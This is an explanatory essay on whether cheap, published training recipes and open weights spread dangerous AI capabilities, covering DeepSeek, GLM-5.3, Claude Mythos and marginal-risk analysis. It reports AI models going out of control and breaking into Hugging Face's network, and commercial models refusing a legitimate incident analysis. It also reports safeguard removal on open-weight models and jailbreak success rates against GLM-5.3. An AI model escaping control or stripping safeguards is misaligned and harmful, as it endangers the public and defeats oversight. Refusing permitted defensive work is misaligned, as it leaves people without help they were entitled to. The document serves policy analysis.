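# Does cheaper, openly documented AI training make frontier capabilities easier to replicate and misuse?

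## How AI models are built, and what can be published about them

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous number of examples to produce text, computer code and other output. The companies with the strongest models mostly sell access to them and disclose little about how they built them. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, published detailed accounts of how it had trained two strong models at what looked like very low cost, and let anyone download the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, have since released strong models. People have argued ever since over whether cheap, openly documented training lets more actors build models close to the frontier (the highest capability any released model has reached at a given date), and whether more people then use those models to do harm.

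### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce those mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion of them, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Anyone with the weights, some software and enough chips can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

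The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. In the next stage, called pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information but makes a poor assistant.

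Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts (reinforcement learning). The reward may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks whether the answer is right. Developers also use post-training to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and replies and bans on abusive accounts, sit outside the weights, so they don't automatically carry over when a developer gives the weights away.

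All of this requires compute, or computing work, which researchers measure in operations or chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining took about 96 percent of that time, while post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2 percent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute each time someone uses a model, especially in "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

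### What a developer can publish or sell

People often call a model "open" without saying whether its developer has released the weights, a paper, or something else. Anyone who receives the weights already has the model, but a paper alone may leave its readers years from having one.

The training recipe is the published account of how a developer built a model: architecture, data preparation, training stages, algorithms and settings. DeepSeek's V3 report, for example, describes a network in which only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are active for each token, or word fragment. It also describes the low-precision arithmetic that saved memory and time, and the scheduling that kept chips busy while data moved between them, and it includes suggestions for chip designers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its first reasoning model, specifies even the learning rate and the number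 of answers (sixteen) that the model produced for each practice question. A competent team that reads these papers can skip many experiments, but to build a model it still needs the chips and the training text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and has not released that collection.

Inference code runs a finished model, and training code makes one. Meta, for example, released its Llama models with inference code but not training code. A team with someone else's training code avoids a lot of engineering work, but it still needs chips and text to train on.

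Few developers release their training data. If a developer releases its data, recipe and training code, another laboratory could in principle repeat the whole run, and would mainly need compute to do so. Researchers can also search the data to learn what went into a model, which is hard to work out from the weights.

By contrast, someone who receives a model's weights gets a working model without training it or paying for the compute and data that went into it. But they don't get the know-how used to train it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, acknowledges that nobody can reproduce the training from start to finish with the weights alone.

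A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, because deleting them from hosting sites leaves the copies on private machines. The developer's filters and account bans do not apply to those copies, so the only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, which a determined user can remove. But Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, and they conclude that misuse of downloaded frontier models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Smaller models need much less but are less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top on a composite index of ability, and the best that runs on a single chip scores twenty-three below.

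A developer that sells access to a model hands over none of these things. Customers send requests through an app or a program and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines. A model that people can use only in this way is a closed model. Its developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, ban users and fix a fault for everyone at once. But customers keep the answers and can train their own models on them. Engineers call this distillation, and it can spread a closed model's abilities to people who have never had access to its weights.

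### The alarm of January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 and its report in December 2024. Specialists had been following the company, and researchers already knew some of its methods, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says that participants in the wider American debate "did not see the lab's success coming". In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It again published both a paper and the weights. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on a number of tests.

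By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the top-rated free application in Apple's US store. The company had given a training cost of $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and investors began to doubt that AI would need as much spending on chips as they had assumed. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent that day. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called it the biggest one-day loss in US history. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke of a "Sputnik moment", a phrase repeated worldwide in reports such as Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025).

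Governments acted within days. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on DeepSeek on 28 January over its handling of user data. Australia and Taiwan banned it from government systems, and South Korea, NASA and the US Navy also imposed blocks (Fortune, 2025). In April, the sponsors of a bipartisan congressional investigation called the company a serious national security threat and accused it of passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025).

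Much of this was about DeepSeek's own service, particularly where the text that people type into it goes. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own computer need not send DeepSeek anything. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* distinguished the service from the weights more carefully than most commentary did. It treated V3's low cost as roughly what existing trends predicted and the free downloads as the real change, and it warned of censorship trained into the weights and of hidden flaws that a developer could plant in them. Those dangers to a model's users are separate from the danger that people will use a model for fraud, hacking or worse. We can learn little about that misuse from a share price or a ban on government phones.

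### Who publishes what today

By September 2025, users had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build a fully open model family, lists Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) alongside DeepSeek as the leading developers of open-weight models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo among the newest entries in its comparison.

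An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training recipe and data are public. These models are usually called "open source", but that term ordinarily implies that the training code is public too, along with the data or at least a full account of it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard for open-source software, and found that none supplied the account of the data that the definition requires.

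*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measures the gap in more detail, checking the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no requirements about pretraining, 15 of which concern data. The 27 open-weight releases met between 1 and 10 requirements, about five on average. The 14 fully open releases met between 14 and 18. Most of the open-weight developers stated how much text they had used, but none released training code or enough information to rebuild the data. The table sets these scores beside the licence terms Lambert lists.

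| Developer and family | Terms on the weights | Pretraining disclosure, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | MIT licence: use, alter and resell freely | 3 (V4-Flash) |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Apache 2.0: similarly free | 5 (Qwen 3) |
| Google, Gemma | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4; use restrictions on earlier versions | 4 (Gemma 3) |
| Meta, Llama | Meta's own licence, with branding and acceptable-use rules | 8 (Llama 3.1) |
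| Moonshot AI, Kimi | K3: separate agreement for inference services above $20 million in revenue | Not scored |
| Z.ai, GLM | MIT for GLM-5.2; GLM-5.3 adds a security review above $10 billion in revenue | Not scored |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Not scored |

Mistral's Ministral 3 also scored 3. DeepSeek, which set off the argument about open recipes, now documents its pretraining less fully than it once did. Its score fell from 6 for its first three releases to 5 for V3, then to 4 and 3. V3 scored only 5 despite its engineering detail because the scoring requirements emphasise data and give no credit for partial answers. They also exclude post-training, which is where R1's novelty lay. A recipe with a low score can therefore still be very useful to other laboratories.

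Developers at the other end release nearly everything. OLMo 3, from the research institute Ai2, scored 17, and a public consortium in Switzerland has released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data public. A developer's willingness to release weights does not reliably indicate how much else it discloses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, some companies score well without releasing weights, while several prominent open-weight developers are quite opaque.

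### Replication and misuse

People tend to argue about two separate questions as if they were one. The first is whether cheaper training and published recipes let more developers build models near the frontier. The second is whether more people cause harm as a result.

Easier replication would not necessarily mean easier misuse, because the people able to replicate a model and the people inclined to misuse one are mostly different. Repeating the V3 training run takes a couple of thousand advanced chips, a vast collection of text and a team that knows how to use both. A fraudster needs none of these, because downloading weights or opening an account with a paid service is much easier. Training recipes could therefore spread widely with little effect on crime, and AI-assisted crime could grow even if nobody replicated a model.

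Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools. Marginal risk is difficult to estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

The questions of replication and misuse overlap in places. A government that can train its own strong model no longer depends on a foreign company that might monitor or cut off its use. A new developer that replicates a frontier model may publish the weights with weak safeguards or none, which would give the model to people who could never have trained one themselves.

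## The case that open recipes spread dangerous capabilities

People who think open recipes make AI more dangerous worry most about a developer that uses published methods to build a dangerous model and then gives the model away. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. Efficient training methods lower the price of a given capability.
2. Publication passes those methods to every developer at once.
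3. More developers then build models that could help someone do serious harm.
4. Some of those developers release the weights with weak safeguards or none.
5. Nobody can take the weights back.
6. Some of the people who download them intend harm.

The first three steps concern recipes and the last three concern weights. Either half of the argument can be true without the other. Many developers might learn to build dangerous models but keep the weights private, and a rich company could train a dangerous model with secret, expensive methods and then publish its weights.

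*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Adler used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. The essay appeared in May 2025, a week after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would "significantly help" people with ordinary scientific training to make biological weapons. Adler expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and feared that one of them would release its model for anyone to download.

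### How recipes could multiply dangerous models

As training gets more efficient, more developers can afford to reach a given capability, which researchers call the access effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, applied this idea to reasoning models in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), within days of R1's release. He used Anthropic's Claude to estimate that DeepSeek had spent $2 million to $3 million on compute to turn V3 into R1. (DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000.) Mowshowitz concluded that anyone with a good base model could now turn it into a reasoning model at a cost "well within the budget of a wide variety of players".

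If so, a recipe can make weights that are already public more dangerous. Thousands of people had V3 on their machines before DeepSeek explained how to improve it. Even a developer that tests a model carefully before release can't test what someone will make of it with methods developed later.

The R1 paper also spared other laboratories some guesswork. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, and outside researchers had four main theories. The computer scientist Sasha Rush, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the simplest, "Guess and Check", was correct. DeepSeek also described two methods, both more elaborate, that it had tried and abandoned. But it disclosed almost nothing about the practice tasks, which another commentator in the same post expected to matter as much over the next few years as datasets had over the previous three.

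It is less clear how many developers could use such a recipe. Adler notes that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and expects that when one company reaches a new level, a handful of others will follow within months and then "considerably more". Mowshowitz is more doubtful. When the software writer Patrick McKenzie suggested that ten thousand companies could now draw up a plan to build a model, Mowshowitz replied that at least 9,900 of them shouldn't try. He argued that a team needs the right hundred engineers, and noted that Meta had spent far more than DeepSeek for worse results.

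Adler's reason for expecting rapid imitation also weakens the case against open recipes. Adler argues that there is "very little 'secret sauce' left": developers broadly know that more data and more chips produce better models, and Anthropic had no special technique that others lacked. That is a good reason to expect dangerous models to multiply, but if the methods are already common knowledge, keeping the next recipe secret would not slow anyone down much. The case against open recipes is strongest when a method is valuable and other developers would not soon have found it themselves.

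### What happens once the weights are out

Adler worries about DeepSeek because anyone can download its models, nobody can enforce safeguards on the copies, and American law doesn't reach the company. Anthropic tested whether R1 would help with biological weapons. Its leaders called R1 the most concerning model they had tested, with few if any guardrails, but said it was not yet very capable in that field. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Adler acknowledges that it has some incentive to say this.

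A more careful developer might not do much better. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on AI safeguards, reported in November 2025 that Hugging Face hosted some 7,000 models that users had deliberately altered to remove their safeguards. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, also said that the best methods for training lasting safeguards into a finished model withstand at most a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Removing hazardous biology from the training text beforehand worked about ten times better, but only in a proof of concept. The count of altered models doesn't show how capable they are or who uses them. But if users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, releasing a dangerous model with good safeguards soon amounts to releasing it without them.

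Nobody seriously disputes that a release is permanent. Even *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a Brussels think tank report otherwise quite sympathetic to open models, treats this as a basic fact about them. People disagree about how much it matters. Mowshowitz wrote that the only known defence was that existing models, including R1, were not yet capable enough to cause the worst harms, and he expected that defence to fail as models improved. The other proposed defence is that well-meaning people will have better AI than attackers. This works only if defenders keep their lead indefinitely and are willing to use it, and if attacking is not too much easier than defending.

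Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and AI, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026, and they told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier. So at least one very violent organisation wants these tools. But *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) opens with a finding about mostly closed services. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A group that can get such help from an ordinary chatbot has less need to download a model's weights.

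Open weights clearly matter more for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found that offenders prefer open models because the models run offline, where nobody can moderate them (quoted in Casper). These offenders don't need a frontier model or a training recipe.

Even people who hold this view admit that it is harder to defend for mass-casualty attacks. Adler concedes that few people want to use biological weapons, and that the difficulty of getting laboratory materials may hold them back more than a lack of knowledge. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with effects "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

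### The warnings of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" given the rate of AI progress, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models of this class and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

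Unlike Mowshowitz's warning, Anthropic's rests on the general pace of progress, and neither announcement mentions published recipes. It doesn't depend on open weights either, since a company could also sell access to a poorly guarded closed model. Other people worried about a leak. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert (2026) quotes this remark in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and judges that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has since crossed the same threshold without the predicted catastrophe.

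In October a Harvard group including Casper and Juelich published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what led to it. The report examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and concludes with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major event. A major event is a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Casper described the prediction about open models in a Harvard Gazette interview, Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects that the model involved will probably be either a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model or an open-weight model.

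This is a cautious forecast. It would be wrong if the attackers had used a well-guarded closed model, but an attack planned with a badly guarded commercial chatbot would confirm it without providing any evidence about open release. The forecast also treats poor safeguards as the cause, regardless of who built the model or how they learned to build it. Recipes matter only indirectly, by affecting how many developers could make these mistakes.

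Others fear harms larger than terrorism. Mowshowitz thinks that once sufficiently capable AI is freely available, competition will push everyone to hand decisions over to it until humans lose control of the future, even if no one means harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the pros and cons of releasing models that could help with weapons, but treats an eventual AI takeover as the greater danger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that nearly all the defences Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes assume that bad actors will not have the weights. By contrast, an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, focuses on violence by non-state groups and predicts that freely available models will drive many of the risks that fall short of human extinction.

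Not everyone who makes this case wants to stop open release. Casper wants better ways to make open-weight models safe, but thinks it is hard to overstate their benefits, which include spreading power more widely and making much safety research possible. Adler calls for mandatory testing and international agreements. In January 2025, Mowshowitz's immediate priorities were to make the large labs more transparent and to seek cooperation with China.

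### GPT-2 and the older debate about publication

AI researchers had a version of this argument in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper on it but released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

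By then the full model was no longer hard to match. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put the weights online. They used OpenAI's paper and other researchers' published code, and assembled a similar collection of text themselves. The recipe had led to a replica within six months. Little harm seems to have followed, because GPT-2 wasn't capable of much. The episode is evidence that withholding weights while publishing the method delays replication only for a limited time. It is weaker evidence about who could copy a frontier model now, because such models cost vastly more to train.

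Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, analysed the problem more generally in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that publishing research helps both people who would misuse it and people who would protect against misuse, so its net effect depends on which group gains more. Attackers gain less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill or resources to apply it. Defenders gain more if the knowledge leads to a fix that spreads easily.

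Computer security specialists generally favour disclosing software flaws because the maker can then release a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply borrowing that norm. Many misuses of AI exploit people or institutions, and no software patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake voice.

Their questions separate cases that the six-step argument treats as one. A paper on efficient training may help a rival laboratory a lot, even if a fraudster can't apply it. The Mythos warning concerns software flaws, which defenders can find with the same tools and repair, so openness is more likely to favour defence there than with biological weapons.

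### Which steps evidence can test

Researchers can measure several of the steps. They can track the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, and examine what other teams built from the R1 paper and whether those teams relied on something else, such as the outputs of a stronger model. They can count the developers near the frontier and time how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Anthropic's June forecast comes due between December 2026 and June 2027. Testers can check directly how well a released model's safeguards hold up.

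It is already clear that releasing weights is permanent and that some people mean harm. The marginal risk of releasing weights is still uncertain, and investigators cannot estimate it without knowing which models attackers used. The Belfer forecast can be checked only after a major attack. As Casper describes it, the forecast sets no deadline, so a year without such an attack would not refute it. The warnings about losing control of AI are even harder to test because they concern systems more capable than any that developers have released.

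## Two cases against: scarce compute and small added risk

People who see little danger in open recipes or weights usually give one of two reasons. Some think a published recipe doesn't get a developer to the frontier, because most developers lack computing power more than knowledge. Others think that letting anyone download even a frontier-class model would add little danger and do a lot of good. The two arguments often appear together, although they start from opposite expectations about whether other developers will catch up.

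### Why efficient training still needs chips

A more efficient training method helps newcomers, which is the access effect, but it also lets a company with tens of thousands of advanced chips train a far better model, which researchers call the performance effect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could read DeepSeek's papers like everyone else, and had far more chips to apply them on. According to the article on DeepSeek in Just Security, a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back, and with more it could have trained a stronger model, made some discoveries sooner and served more customers. The article's conclusion was the opposite of that reached by investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because they expected DeepSeek's methods to reduce demand for chips.

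Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar case that month. Chen congratulated DeepSeek on having "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1, but thought people had overreacted to the cost. Developers could now improve a model through both pretraining and reasoning, Chen argued, so they could combine the two to reach a given ability more cheaply or spend more on both, as OpenAI intended to do. Chen added that a company that can serve a model cheaply can't necessarily build a better one. OpenAI had an obvious interest in playing down a cheap rival. But Chen's compliment is also evidence that secrecy had achieved little, since DeepSeek had found some of the ideas OpenAI had kept to itself.

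DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 left out staff, chip purchases and preliminary experiments. A team that wants to find the next method rather than just copy V3 has to pay for such experiments, including the ones that fail. According to Just Security, algorithmic progress normally halves training costs every eight months. At that pace, a final training run for a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. V3 was therefore not unusually cheap for its date, and a team that copied it would have reached a level that OpenAI had passed almost two years earlier. R1 fits this account less well, because it matched o1 within months and DeepSeek offered it at about 4 percent of o1's price.

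Running a model takes compute too. Reasoning models give better answers the longer they work on a problem, so an organisation's chips determine both how many copies it can run and how well each one performs. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Lambert guessed that a model the size of Claude Mythos might have eight trillion weights and need about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can pay for that than can download the weights. An attacker would also need the software tools that let a model act on a computer, and Anthropic had disclosed little about the ones Mythos used.

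These costs would stop a hobbyist, but a government or a profitable ransomware gang could afford $10,000 a day for a while. Not every user needs their own chips, either. The podcast notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) link to two companies that sell access to open-weight models with their trained refusals removed. Such a company buys or rents the chips and spreads the cost over its customers.

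A more basic weakness of the compute argument is that it explains why the leaders stay ahead, but followers still eventually reach each level of ability. A model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after OpenAI has built a better model.

A large advantage in compute has not produced an ever-growing lead either. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observed in February that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had vastly more resources than the developers of open models, yet open models remained about six months behind. He had expected the gap to widen. He suggested one possible reason: performance rises only with the logarithm of compute, so a developer must multiply its compute for each further step of improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability. In its tests, the June 2026 open-weight model GLM-5.2 did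 about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

The argument that scarce compute limits replication applies better to training recipes than to model weights, because anyone who downloads the weights already has the result of the developer's training.

### The marginal-risk test

The other argument is about how much harm is added when people do get hold of capable models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step test of this added harm, called marginal risk. Its 25 authors came from universities, think tanks, and organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. One of its worked examples was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

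An analyst first names the threat, here lone hackers, small groups and states that look for flaws to exploit, and then asks how much of this already happens without open models. Attackers had already used automated tools for years, and they had an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while a defender must deal with them all. Next, the analyst looks at existing defences. Defenders can scan their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

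The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to automate the search for software flaws. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, because a developer monitoring its users can't easily distinguish a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same. The fifth step is to consider how defenders could adapt. Google was already using language models to explain what malicious files do, and researchers had used them to improve a popular bug-finding tool. The authors judged the marginal risk low.

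The last step is to state the assumptions behind the verdict. One was that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them. The other was that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

The paper found considerable marginal risk, however, when it applied the test to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people without any skill make such images of a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Victims had already come forward, and the paper found no good way to stop people from using models they already had.

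By autumn 2026 some of the assumptions about vulnerability detection looked doubtful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. A month after that release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published tests they had run at Anthropic. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious users could do, though it could also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's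 own warning is consistent with these findings.

The answer to the fourth step has changed for capability, because an open model can now do the work. This does not establish whether attackers have caused more damage with it. The assumption about access held for a few months, while selected defenders had Mythos and attackers had nothing comparable.

How much risk a model adds depends largely on the baseline the analyst chooses. Some critics argued that even Mythos added little to what people already had. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes an experiment in which the security expert Stanislav Fort tested whether eight existing models could find a decades-old flaw that Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding. All eight found it. This is a fair objection to some of the publicity, but a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it, and turning it into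 a working attack is a separate task.

The baseline also changes as new models are released. Once GLM-5.3 is freely available, the next model of equal ability adds almost no risk by this test, even if GLM-5.3 added a lot. Tse and colleagues say a comparison made at release can't settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can retrain the model afterwards. They want developers to repeat the comparison when circumstances change, and they add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

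Kapoor and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. An incomplete study leaves the marginal risk unknown, so it doesn't show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers, and they set aside the possibility of an AI takeover, Mowshowitz's main worry. They define openness by weights alone, so they don't examine what a published recipe adds.

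### The claimed benefits

The benefit to research is the easiest to demonstrate. Scientists who study how a model works internally need its weights. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments, and their filters block some legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people abuse each other online. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers also need the training data to trace a model's biases to their origin.

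Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, go further and argue that openness makes AI safer because more engineers can train out unwanted behaviour, such as censorship, and fix bugs in the software that runs the models. They rely on an old principle of open-source programming, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The principle is reasonable for the software around a model, but weights are harder to inspect because nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers the way programmers read source code. Engineers who can train out censorship can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

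Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can keep confidential data there, which matters to hospitals and banks. Hugging Face did this after an autonomous AI system broke into its network in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. The analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems.

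Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models, which had gone out of control, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). In this case, closed models carried out the attack and an open-weight model helped with the defence. This is only one incident, and Hugging Face said it was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. Closed developers could also solve much of the problem by restricting known defenders less, as Anthropic did when it shared Mythos.

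In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) thinks defenders would gain more than attackers from wide access. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so Saxe expects them to gain less from new tools. Saxe wants American companies to release more open weights and to make closed models widely available with monitoring. The argument's weak point is that defenders don't act as one group. A software company may repair a flaw within a day, but a small hospital that doesn't install the update remains exposed.

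Supporters also want to limit the power of a few companies and governments. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter written soon after, describes businesses and states looking for AI "that no one else can terminate". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions could concentrate power and divert money from repairing vulnerable infrastructure. Some motives are more commercial. In a lecture, Lambert noted that investors want to protect their companies and that large firms want products that complement their own to be cheap.

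Open weights let start-ups build products without paying Anthropic or OpenAI, but they are less help to a company that wants to train its own model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the compute for Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and they expected open release to do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

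Lambert, who builds open models and campaigns for them, made the boldest version of the small-risk argument in autumn 2026. In a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, he argued that Anthropic seemed to have been wrong to present Mythos as a new class of weapon. He noted that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

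Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He thought events were about to refute the prediction made by people who feared open weights.

A wave of serious software flaws came to light within weeks. On 25 October, Lambert and a colleague asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong. On 30 October, in the post that quotes the original passage, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by it but was nervous. He said he isn't a security expert and should have explained what he meant by "fine". He was no longer sure the word fit an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had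 predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

Lambert still held to his central claim that attackers need more than a capable model. Epoch AI, a research group, had used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Lambert on much else, also saw no major damage so far. But people testing security had carried out most of the important break-ins, and Mowshowitz (2026) called the situation "borrowed time" in *AI #192*.

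The experience with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. Defenders had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and they used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, by Fasano and colleagues' count. That release would have given attackers the same tool before defenders had done any of this work. A quiet month after a release is also limited evidence, since criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims may not notice an intrusion at once. Lambert may still be right, but he would need evidence from a model that attackers and defenders got at the same time.

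### Copies that lag and copies that catch up

According to the compute argument, openness is harmless because copies stay behind the leaders. Lambert argued in the autumn that openness is tolerable even when a copy is as good as the original. Evidence for one argument can therefore weaken the other. Z.ai's release, which came close to Mythos in about five months, made it harder to believe that scarce compute keeps dangerous abilities in a few hands, but it also gave Lambert a test case for his argument.

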